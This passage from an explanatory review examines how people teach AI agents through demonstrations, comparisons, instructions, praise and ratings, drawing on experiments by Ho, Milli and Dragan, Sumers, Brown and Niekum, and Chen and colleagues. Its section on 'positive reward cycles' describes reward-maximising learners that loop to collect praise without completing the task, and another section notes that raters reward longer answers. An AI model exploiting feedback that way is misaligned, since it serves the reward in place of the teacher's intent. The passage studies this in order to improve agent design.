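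The researchers then split the participants into two groups and told both which colours were safe. People in the "Do" group played for points worth two cents each. People in the "Show" group did too, but the researchers also told them that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's winnings would be added to their own bonus. In *Communication in Action*, a longer analysis of the same demonstrations, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) add that the observer would not see the demonstrator's score. After two exclusions for missing data, each group had 29 people.

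The Do group took efficient routes to the yellow tile. The Show group wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth between two safe colours.

| Average per participant | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first such tile | 0.82 | 0.87 |
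| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Stepping back and forth is a good way to teach a literal observer, even though it looks pointless. Suppose the observer treats each step as a separate choice between an orange tile and an equally useful white one. With β = 1, it expects a person to step on orange half the time if orange is safe and about 12% of the time if orange costs 2 points. Each step on orange therefore multiplies the odds that orange is safe by about 4.2. If the observer starts out 50% sure that orange is safe, that probability rises to 81% after one step, 95% after two and 99% after three.

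The two groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles did not lower the score. The experiment therefore shows that people teach when it doesn't reduce their reward, but provides little evidence about whether they would give up reward to teach, as the person making paperclips and staples should.

A simpler experiment in the same paper had three possible goals on a grid. Reaching a goal already reveals which one the person wanted, but people who were asked to show their goal were more likely to choose a route that ruled out the others early. They did so on 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. Some also swerved on their way to one of the goals, on 0.83 of three trials compared with 0.26. The researchers' model of teaching did not predict the swerving, so people departed from it even in this very small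 task.

To check that the Show group was not just moving more randomly, Ho and colleagues fitted two models to each participant in the coloured-tile task. In one model the person cares only about points, and in the other she also cares about what an observer will believe. The points-only model was adequate for the Do group, but the data clearly ruled it out for the Show group.

These demonstrations helped even an algorithm that did not account for teaching. Ho and colleagues gave them to a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, which estimates how good or bad each colour is on a continuous scale. Its estimates were closer to the truth when it learned from the Show group's demonstrations. A literal agent can therefore benefit from human teaching without being modified.

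### Which mistake costs more

An agent can misjudge a person in two ways. It can interpret a teacher as if she were just doing the task, or it can look for a lesson in the behaviour of someone who was not teaching. Milli and Dragan proved a result about these mistakes that holds in any common-payoff game. Write *H_L* and *H_P* for the literal and pedagogic human, *R_L* and *R_P* for the literal and pragmatic agent, and *U* for the payoff they share. Then

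$$U(H_P, R_P) \ \ge\ U(H_P, R_L) \ \ge\ U(H_L, R_L) \ \ge\ U(H_L, R_P) .$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. *R_P* is a best response to *H_P*, so *R_L* cannot do better with her.
2. *H_P* does at least as well as *H_L* when the partner is *R_L*, because that is how the model defines her.
3. *R_L* is a best response to *H_L*, so *R_P* cannot do better with her.

The proof makes much stronger assumptions about the agent than about the human. Each agent must respond perfectly to its model of the human. The human only has to do at least as well as she would by behaving literally, and can otherwise be irrational in any way. The result also applies to any two neighbouring levels further up the chain of reasoning.

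The lawn example shows the ranking in numbers. Suppose the agent must state a probability for each preference after watching one walk, and both players lose the square of the probability it gave to the wrong one. Under this penalty, an agent does best by stating its true posterior. With an even prior, the average losses are:

| | Literal agent | Pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.056 | 0 |
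| Literal human | 0.167 | 0.250 |

The worst result comes from a pragmatic agent watching a literal human, whose walk on the pavement can make it wrongly certain.

Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal agent is more robust. But their ranking compares a literal agent that has a teacher with a pragmatic agent that has a non-teacher. A designer cannot choose which kind of person the agent will face, so the useful comparison is between two agents facing the same person. In the lawn example, the pragmatic agent saves 0.056 with each teacher and loses an extra 0.083 with each non-teacher, so it is the better choice if more than 60% of people teach.

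That threshold varies a great deal from game to game. In the block task, it depends on how many people want the wide shape:

| Share who want the wide shape | Gain from the pragmatic robot if people teach | Loss from it if they do not | Share of teachers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.85 | 89% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 14% |

The ranking holds in all three rows, but the literal robot is clearly safer in the first row and the pragmatic robot is clearly safer in the last. A designer choosing between them needs to know how people actually teach.

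### The two agents with real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested both agents on the coloured-tile demonstrations. Each agent started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, updated them after every move, and finally guessed the most probable one. The literal agent modelled a person who chooses moves for points, with Boltzmann noise. The pragmatic agent modelled a person who also values teaching, and whose reward for each move is

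$$r + \kappa \,\big(b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}}\big) .$$

Here *r* is the points earned, the bracketed term is the increase in a literal agent's belief in the true reward function, and κ sets how much she cares about that increase. The values of κ and the noise came from earlier work that fitted them to human demonstrations.

As the theory predicts, the pragmatic agent did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal agent did with people who were teaching. Contrary to the theory, the literal agent guessed correctly slightly more often than the pragmatic agent when people were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pragmatic agent's model of teaching exactly, the pragmatic agent did better, as expected. It therefore failed with people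 because real teachers differed from that model.

One possible explanation is that some people in the Show group did not teach, or taught only some of the time. The pedagogic model described 70.0% of that group better than the literal model did. The literal model better described 89.7% of the Do group. Milli and Dragan then simulated a population in which only 70% of people followed the pedagogic model. The pragmatic agent's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal agent's barely changed.

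They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles, choosing each move pedagogically with probability α and literally otherwise. The best value of α for the whole group was 0.5. Even α = 0.01 or 0.99 predicted people's moves far better than either pure style, probably because a pure model assigns almost zero probability to some moves that people made. The best value also varied widely between individuals, and when the simulation included this variation, the pragmatic agent's accuracy again fell to 90%.

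Mixed teaching styles are only part of the explanation, since a pragmatic agent with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan infer that people also departed from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal agent was more robust to those too. Giving the pragmatic agent the mixed model did not improve its accuracy, even though that model predicted people's behavior much better.

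Human observers did not show the same weakness. In their follow-up, Ho and colleagues showed the demonstrations to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe. They told only some of these observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Watching someone from the Show group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. Being told about the communication multiplied them by 1.14, a small but significant gain. The researchers found no sign that this helped less when the demonstrator had only been doing the task.

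The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Human observers judged one colour at a time, while Milli and Dragan's agents had to get all three right. People may also understand teaching more flexibly than the formula with κ allows. The gain for human observers suggests that pragmatic interpretation can work with real teachers, but the reanalysis shows that this model of teaching was not good enough to produce that gain.

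### Predicting behaviour and inferring preferences

Milli and Dragan constructed a small example in which giving the pragmatic agent a model that predicts people better, as engineers would normally do to fix it, makes the agent worse. In the example, a person has preference A or B and can do *x*, *y* or *z*. The data contain nine observations.

| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed with preference A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
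| Observed with preference B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1, if she prefers A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, if she prefers B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if she prefers A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, if she prefers B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. To score how well a model predicts behaviour, one multiplies the probabilities it gives to the nine actions:

$$\text{Model 1: } \left(\tfrac23\right)^6\left(\tfrac13\right)^3 \approx 0.0033, \qquad \text{Model 2: } \left(\tfrac23\right)^4\left(\tfrac13\right)^5 \approx 0.0008 .$$

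Model 1 is four times better at prediction. An agent, however, sees the action and has to infer the preference. Under either model, *x* proves that she prefers A and *z* proves that she prefers B, so only the three observations of *y* matter. With an even prior, an agent using Model 1 gives each preference a probability of 1/2 after *y*. An agent using Model 2 gives 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B. One of the three people who did *y* preferred A and two preferred B, so the probabilities that the agent gives to the true preferences multiply to

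$$\text{Model 1: } \left(\tfrac12\right)^3 = 0.125, \qquad \text{Model 2: } \tfrac13\left(\tfrac23\right)^2 \approx 0.148 .$$

Model 2 is better at inference. (Milli and Dragan print a cube in place of the last square, which would reverse the result, but their data give the square.)

The example works because the agent has the wrong prior. Six of the nine observations come from people who prefer B, but the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 for that preference. Model 2 overestimates how often such people do *y*, and this error happens to compensate for the bad prior. If the agent started with a probability of 2/3 instead, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128.

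A wrong prior can't explain the coloured-tile results, because every participant demonstrated all eight reward functions and the agents gave each function equal probability. Even when the prior is right, a model that predicts behaviour better can infer preferences worse. A model that badly misjudges how fast people walk, but makes the same error whatever their preferences, will predict their behaviour poorly and still infer their preferences well. Another model may be right about their speed but slightly wrong about how often they avoid the grass, which is the only behaviour that depends on their preferences. A designer could choose the model that infers preferences best, but Milli and Dragan warn that such a model is harder to fit. They suggest making agents easier to teach instead, and think simpler agents might be better for this reason.

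### Average results and the power to correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a person has more control over a pragmatic robot, even if its model of her is wrong. Both pairs are right about the block task because they measure different things. Milli and Dragan rank robots by average payoff when people behave in a given way, and the literal robot ranks higher if nobody teaches. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider what a person could achieve by changing her behaviour. Someone who wants the wide shape may be unable to get it from the literal robot. Someone who wants the tall shape and places her block at the side gets the wrong result from the pragmatic robot, but she can get the tall shape next time by placing the block on top.

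This control is of little use unless people can see the robot's mistake and try again. Participants in the coloured-tile experiment were not told what their partner had learned, so they could not adjust their teaching. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence about people's first attempts at teaching, but it does not test whether they would learn to steer a pragmatic agent.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proofs assume that the human teaches as the robot's model predicts, so their claim about wrong models rests on reasoning about how the robot works, not on tests with people. A person can also have control without knowing how to use it. For now, Milli and Dragan have the stronger evidence about what to expect from untrained users, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have identified a real drawback of the literal design that average accuracy does not measure.

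### What labellers believe about the agent

A person may also choose her feedback according to what she thinks the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies this in people who compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if a labeller recommends it to a clumsy driver, the car may go over the edge.

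Suppose the cliff road is worth 1 if the car stays on and −1 if it falls off, and the inland road is worth 0. If the labeller thinks the car will fall 10% of the time, she values the cliff road at 0.8 and prefers it. But if the trained car will fall 70% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.4, and her label teaches the car to take the worse road.

Their model uses the Boltzmann formula, but it scores each clip by

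$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) .$$

Here π is the behaviour the labeller expects from the agent after training. The *advantage* *A^π* is how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do in that situation, assuming it follows π afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues build on a model in which labellers imagine a perfect agent, but they allow a labeller to imagine a worse one.

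They then ask what a labeller ought to believe. Their answer is whatever belief produces the labels that lead to the best policy that training can actually achieve with the available clips. She should assume a perfect agent only if training can produce one, for instance with unlimited error-free labels and no limit on what the agent can learn. If she misjudges the value of an action by at most δ, the trained policy loses no more than

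$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma} .$$

With γ = 0.9, misjudging a value by 1 point can therefore lead to a loss of up to 10 points. The proof covers a simple case, in which the labeller compares single steps without error and the agent learns to follow all her labels, storing a separate choice for each situation.

Simulations on a 7-by-7 grid with two cliff squares tested a case where the agent often slips. The table's columns give the probability that the agent makes a random move, and its rows give the probability that a simulated labeller assumes when comparing clips. The numbers are average returns after training.

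| Labeller assumes | Agent never slips | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never slips | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the labeller who is right about the agent gets the best result, as Dandekar and colleagues expected. At 10%, however, it is better to assume a perfect agent. The table also suggests, though they don't discuss it, that a labeller in this grid who doesn't know how often the agent slips would be safest assuming that it never does. That assumption comes within 1.09 points of the best result in every column, while each of the others is at least 4.4 points short in some column. Other tasks may well differ, especially if falling has worse consequences.

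Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real people's beliefs about an agent affect their labels. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally.

Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extreme confidence. The three groups differed overall (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one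 who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the opposite. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

The videos changed both people's labels and what they said about the car's abilities, which fits the theory. But seeing a crash might also make people more concerned about safety in general, and the experiment can't fully separate that from a lower opinion of this particular car. The analysis also left out many participants, and all the less confident answers from the rest. The experiment is good evidence that a short video can influence labels, but weaker evidence of why.

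An agent trained on such labels could easily misinterpret them. If a labeller prefers the cautious clip because she doesn't trust the car, an agent that assumes she compared only the clips will infer that she likes slow driving. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limitations, or showing them videos of its current behaviour at intervals during training. The videos must be representative, because showing unrepresentative ones would manipulate the labels.

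### Whether behaviour can reveal a person's bias

An agent could try to learn how a person behaves instead of assuming it. In their follow-up, Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that did not know whether a demonstrator was trying to teach. The observer assigned a higher probability to teaching when it watched people from the Show group, so their moves carried some evidence of their intentions.

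Such evidence is not always available. If grass is off limits, the literal and the pedagogic human both take the pavement every time, so watching more walks does not help an agent tell them apart. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for people who misjudge their own experiences. In the paper's model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options that each succeed at some unknown rate. She learns from the results and picks each option in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be the best. An observer sees her choices but not the results.

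Suppose she sometimes remembers a bad song as a good one. If she recognises a success with probability *u* and mistakes a failure for a success with probability *v*, an option with a true success rate μ appears to her to succeed at the rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu) .$$

If *u* = 1 and *v* = 1/2, she will experience success rates of 75% and 90% from two playlists that she would enjoy 50% and 80% of the time if she judged every song correctly. Her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased listener who starts with the same beliefs and enjoys the playlists 75% and 90% of the time, so more data can't help the observer tell them apart. In simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices were right 50.0% of the time, the same as guessing.

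The prospects are better for detecting confirmation bias, in which a person ignores evidence against an option she already believes in. This bias can keep her choosing inferior options. In one simulation, a biased user had lost 17 times as much in this way as an unbiased one after 1,000 choices. An observer can test for the bias by making a favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user then gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The two types' next choices overlapped by no more than 10% after 16 rounds when the observer could also force the user to stay with the option, and after 27 rounds when the user chose freely.

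The test doesn't work for every bias. If a user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, the observer learns nothing new from a forced failure, and the user still looks like an unbiased user with worse options. Biechy and colleagues also leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching. They did not test any of this on people, and they warn that 16 forced failures in a row would badly frustrate a real user, make her lose trust in the system or drive her away. Since faking results would also deceive her, they suggest that tests with people use real counter-evidence, in low-stakes settings and with consent.

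## Choosing between demonstrations, rewards, comparisons and words

A person who wants an agent to keep off her lawn can walk around the lawn to demonstrate, scold the agent when it steps on the grass, pick the better of two routes, or tell it what she wants. Each form of feedback can convey only some things about her preferences. Even when she and the agent want the same outcome, the wrong form can leave the agent unsure of what she wants or teach it something she didn't mean.

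### One yes-or-no answer

Suppose a person's ideal brightness for a lamp is a number θ between 0 and 1, and the agent considers every value equally likely. The agent chooses a setting *x*, and both of them lose (*x* − θ)². Without feedback, the agent does best by choosing 1/2, and the expected loss is

$$\int_0^1 \left(\theta - \tfrac12\right)^2 d\theta = \tfrac{1}{12} .$$

Now let her answer one question, whether her ideal is above one half. The agent then chooses 3/4 if she answers yes and 1/4 if she answers no. Guessing the middle of an interval of width *w* costs *w*²/12 on average, so the expected loss falls to 1/48. If she can name any one of *N* equal intervals, it falls to

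$$\frac{1}{12N^2} .$$

Each further yes-or-no answer doubles the number of intervals, which divides the loss by four, to 1/192 after two answers and 1/768 after three.

A comparison works like a yes-or-no question, because she picks whichever setting is closer to her ideal. If she chooses between 0.4 and 0.6, her answer shows which side of 0.5 her ideal is on, which leaves an expected loss of about 0.021. A choice between 0.2 and 0.4 splits the scale at 0.3 instead, and the expected loss is then (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

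A person with two buttons marked "dimmer" and "brighter" can help decide where the split between them falls. Suppose a lamp's brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the agent assumes that people press "dimmer" when their ideal is below 0.3. It then sets the lamp to 0.15 or 0.65, depending on the button. Anyone whose ideal is below 0.4, such as 0.35, gets closer to it by pressing "dimmer". If the agent learns this and adjusts its settings, the split moves to 0.4, then 0.45, and eventually settles at 0.5, which is also the best place for it. The remaining loss comes entirely from having only two buttons. When the person and the agent have different objectives, messages can also become coarse because the agent has reason to distrust more precise ones.

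### Instructions and descriptions

Words can convey far more than one button press, but the speaker still has to decide what to talk about. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions, which name an action to take and so give the agent part of a policy, with descriptions, which tell the agent what some feature is worth and so give it part of the reward function.

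Their setting is a *contextual bandit*, a series of separate choices in which the agent sees the features of each option before it picks one. A guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. Green mushrooms are worth 2 points, red ones 0 and blue ones −2. Spots add 1 point, stripes subtract 1 and solid patterns add 0. That makes nine kinds of mushroom, and each patch contains three. The guide knows these values and can see the first patch, but not the later ones.

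A literal agent that gets an instruction takes the named mushroom if the patch has one and otherwise picks at random. If it gets a description, it uses the stated value for the feature described and treats all other features as worth zero on average.

In this example, the first patch has a spotted red, a solid red and a spotted blue mushroom, and the agent always picks from the mushrooms it expects to be best. The table gives the expected points from three possible messages.

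| Message | First patch | Each later patch | Total over 1 patch | Total over 2 | Total over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the spotted red one | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Blue is worth −2 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 2.43 |
| Green is worth +2 | 0 | 1.29 | 0 | 1.29 | 2.57 |

The instruction gets the best mushroom in the first patch, but it is useless in the two thirds of later patches that have no spotted red one. The message about green does nothing in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, and is the most useful one afterwards. Which message is best therefore depends on how long the agent will act alone. Sumers and colleagues call this number of patches the horizon, *H*, and treat it as a measure of the agent's autonomy. Their speaker weighs the two kinds of benefit by

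$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}} .$$

They simulated a speaker for all 84 possible first patches. With a horizon of 1, instructions earned 1.75 points on average, the most that any agent could earn. Descriptions came close, because one feature is often enough to single out the best of three mushrooms, but this advantage shrinks when the agent has more options. As the horizon grew, descriptions did better.

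A pragmatic agent can use the form of the message as evidence too. If the guide gives an instruction, she is probably thinking only of the patch in front of her, so the agent should not generalise much from it. A description suggests she has later patches in mind. Sumers and colleagues built an agent that infers how far ahead the guide is thinking together with the values of the features, so it doesn't have to assume she is teaching for the long term.

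They tested this on messages from real people. They recruited 119 participants, of whom 99 passed the checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists who would visit one, two or four patches, picking each message from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never learned what the tourists did. All but three used both kinds of message. Participants favoured instructions for tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions for those who would visit two or four, as the model predicts.

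The researchers then gave all 2,772 messages to several agents. They measured how well each agent would do in an unknown later patch. They also let each agent keep learning by trial and error and measured its regret over 25 choices.

| Agent | Points per later patch | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | not reported | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
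| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, told the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Every pragmatic agent did better than the literal one, even those that assumed a fixed and often wrong horizon. In Milli and Dragan's test with the coloured tiles, by contrast, the pragmatic agent had no advantage with real teachers. Sumers and colleagues' task was easier for a pragmatic agent because it knew every message the speaker could have chosen and what each meant. They had also tuned its model of the speaker on the same messages. Most of the pragmatic agent's advantage came from instructions, which a literal agent cannot generalise at all.

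People departed from the model in one respect, by regularly choosing a true description when an exaggeration was likely to earn the tourist more points. Exaggerating, for example by claiming that spots are worth 2 points, can help because a slightly unreliable agent then follows the advice more consistently. Sumers and colleagues conclude that an agent could infer more from descriptions if it expected them to be true.

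### Praise that an agent can collect

Praise and scolding are ambiguous in a different way. A biscuit given to a dog for a good step is both a comment on the step and something the dog wants. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied whether people who teach with rewards and punishments intend them as comments or as incentives, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

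The distinction matters because standard reinforcement learning treats every reward as something to accumulate. Suppose a dog's owner wants it to follow a path to the house. She gives praise worth 0.5 for each step towards the door, a treat worth 1 for going in, and nothing for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dog standing just outside the door can get 1 by entering, which ends the exercise. Or it can step back and forward for ever, which is worth

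$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9^3 \times 0.5 + \dots = \frac{0.45}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.37 .$$

If an owner praises her dog for each step towards the door but doesn't scold it for stepping back, a reward-maximising dog will never go in, because it can keep earning praise by stepping back and forth. Ho and colleagues call this a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of steps that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain. The owner can break the cycle by scolding each step back or by praising the dog only when it goes through the door.

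A learner that treats feedback as comment has no reason to loop. It asks which policy π\* the teacher has in mind, and updates its belief after each piece of feedback *f* on an action *a* in state *s*:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*) .$$

If the teacher praises right steps 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, praising a step once raises the probability that it was right from 50% to 90%. More praise for the same step would make the learner more certain, but the learner gains nothing by going back to get more praise.

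Participants in the experiments trained a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The path ran up the left side and along the top to the house, and the other four tiles were a garden that the dog had to avoid. The dog could start in the bottom left corner, go up twice, right once, down twice through the garden and left to where it began. A teacher who praises each correct step and scolds each wrong one will praise four of these six steps and scold two. If praise and scolding are equally strong, each lap gives the dog a net reward, and a dog that values later rewards highly enough will keep circling.

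In one experiment, 39 people gave feedback on every single step the dog could take, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). The six-step lap earned the dog 1.20 on average. Thirty-six of the 39 gave feedback containing at least one positive reward cycle, judged partly by their own answers about what a dog would prefer. Thirty-five said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise than no feedback at all, so they weren't assuming that dogs ignore the future. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same data, found only one participant whose feedback would suit a reward-maximising learner.

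Some people praised correct steps and scolded wrong ones, but about as many praised the dog just for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues had not predicted this. With this feedback, the dog can earn praise in a loop even more easily, by walking up and down the path.

The type of reward made no detectable difference. Thirty-six of the 40 people who could give only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, produced positive cycles, as did 35 of the 40 who could only scold or praise.

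People reduced their rewards as the dog improved. In a version where 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, the lap still earned it 0.67 on the last day. In a longer version, after the dog had behaved perfectly for seven days, the lap's net reward was no longer distinguishable from zero, although people still rewarded individual steps along the path. Teachers may therefore eventually remove some loops, but only if the learner first learns to behave correctly.

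In three further experiments with 180 people each, participants trained one of six algorithms over ten simulated days. Four maximised reward, and two treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting the second kind to finish the task. The reward-maximising learners tended to collect praise on the path without finishing. Those with a correct model of the grid were even harder to train than those that learned by habit, because they are better at finding the most rewarding behaviour. The results were similar when the learner was presented as a child on his way to the bathroom.

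All six algorithms were able to learn the task in simulations where the teacher rewarded only entering the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards. People could have switched to this feedback when they saw the dog looping, but the researchers found no evidence that they cut the rewards for intermediate steps more when the learner was exploiting them.

These results all come from one small grid, and people might adapt if they had more time. But the same pattern appeared in every version, which is a strong case for designing agents to interpret praise as a comment on their behavior. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one.

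### The fewest examples that teach a preference

A teacher who knows how the agent learns can also plan a whole set of examples in advance. In *machine teaching*, she looks for the smallest training set that leads a given learning algorithm to the right result. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) applies this idea to demonstrations.

A demonstration shows that the person's route was at least as good for her as any alternative. If *w* lists the value of each feature, and μ lists how often a route encounters each one (with later encounters discounted), then for every alternative

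$$w^{\top}\left(\mu_{\text{chosen}} - \mu_{\text{other}}\right) \ge 0 .$$

Each inequality rules out some reward functions. The teacher needs enough inequalities to rule out every reward function that would make the agent behave differently from her.

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six cells. In one version, the cells form two rows of three, with the exit at the top left and a grey cell in the middle of the top row. The agent loses 1 point for crossing a white cell and *g* points for crossing the grey one. Of these two penalties, it has to learn only *g*, which is 5.5 for this person.

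- If she starts at the bottom middle, she can reach the exit through the grey cell, at a cost of *g*, or through the bottom left, at a cost of 1. She takes the white route, so the agent learns that *g* is at least 1.
- If she starts at the top right, she can go straight through the grey cell or take a detour through the three white cells of the bottom row. She takes the detour, so *g* is at least 3.

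If the agent sees only the demonstration from the bottom middle, it might settle on *g* = 2 and cut through the grey cell when it starts at the top right. The demonstration from the top right is enough by itself, because on this grid any *g* above 3 leads to the same best route from every cell.

The agent still cannot determine whether *g* is 4 or 40, which will matter if it later moves to a grid where the detour is ten cells long. So a set of examples that is optimal in one environment can be inadequate in another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) addresses teaching across several environments with several kinds of feedback.

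Comparisons can estimate *g* more precisely. Suppose *g* lies somewhere between 0 and 16 and the agent needs to know which two whole numbers it falls between. If the agent picks the comparisons, it needs four, halving the range each time. The teacher needs only two because she already knows the answer. She can show that she prefers five white cells to the grey one, and the grey one to six white cells. Brown and Niekum use optimal teaching sets in this way to estimate the fewest questions an agent could need.

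On larger problems, trying every combination to find the smallest set of demonstrations would take far too long. Brown and Niekum's method lists the inequalities that define the person's behaviour, discards the redundant ones, then repeatedly adds the demonstration that supplies the most inequalities still missing. On 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, it took about a second and chose about 17 single-step demonstrations on average. The agent then chose a wrong action in 0.7% of cells. An earlier method, which stops when it can't reduce its estimate of the remaining uncertainty, took nearly three hours and chose about eight demonstrations. With those, the agent chose a wrong action in 19% of cells.

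Brown and Niekum also designed a pragmatic agent, which favours reward functions under which the demonstrations look both optimal and well chosen. On the six-cell grid, such an agent would also infer from a single demonstration starting at the bottom middle that *g* is probably below 3, because a teacher who wanted it always to avoid the grey cell would have started at the top right. In a simulated ball-sorting task, this agent learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard one. But the demonstrations came from the teaching algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a person who simply started from the nearest cell.

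Few people could work out an optimal teaching set themselves. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) proposes using machine teaching to coach them. It hypothesizes that this guidance will improve their teaching and that the improvement will carry over to other skills.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

In the mushroom task, the guide and the agent agreed on what "spotted" meant. When people describe what they want from a language model with words such as "factual" or "creative", the model's developers have to decide which features of a response those words refer to. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined how such statements relate to the same people's ratings.

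Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 responses from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people. The data came from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Participants first rated how important several qualities of AI responses were to them, including factuality, safety and creativity. Each then held a few conversations, in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated every answer from 1 to 100.

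Answer length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Among answers to the same prompt, one that was a standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for the other measured features and the model that wrote it. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.1 points lower.

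Whether people's priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used features of the text to measure qualities, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. People who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, reward the matching feature detectably more. The researchers then used other participants' perceptions of each model. By this measure, people who prioritised factuality gave higher ratings to models that others found factual, and the same was true on average across the seven qualities studied.

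The stated priorities were informative, but the text features were poor measures of what people meant by them. People also thought longer answers were more factual, whether or not they were. If someone says she values facts, and an agent uses her high ratings to learn what factual answers look like, it may learn to write longer answers.

Concrete requests better predicted how people rated length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. But shifting the balance of requests one standard deviation towards shorter answers reduced the 5.6-point effect of length by only about 0.8 points, so many people who sometimes asked for brevity probably still rated longer answers higher. An agent that learned only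 from their ratings would miss those requests. The automatic rules for detecting requests missed most indirect ones, so the true relationship could be stronger or weaker.

Knowing more about a person barely helped to predict their choices. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding people's stated priorities gave no detectable improvement, and adding their concrete requests raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better model of the average person raised it by 1.11 points. People differed consistently in what they rewarded, but about six conversations each were too few to estimate any one person's tastes reliably.

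Chen and colleagues note two similar results. PRISM-X, which brought back 530 of the same participants two years later, found that training a model on one person's feedback was only slightly better than training it on everyone's. LiteraryTaste compared 60 readers' stated tastes with their choices between pairs of creative texts and found that the stated tastes were of limited use for predicting the choices. These studies examine what people's feedback reveals, not how a language model interprets a correction during a conversation. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people directly about observable properties such as length, and checking the answers against their later choices.

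## What the agent believes before any feedback arrives

A streaming service may assume that a new listener wants current hits, and a writing assistant may assume that its user wants the length and tone most people like. These assumptions save effort for people with common tastes. Someone with unusual tastes has to give feedback to overcome them, and the amount needed depends on the agent's prior.

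### How many answers a preference costs

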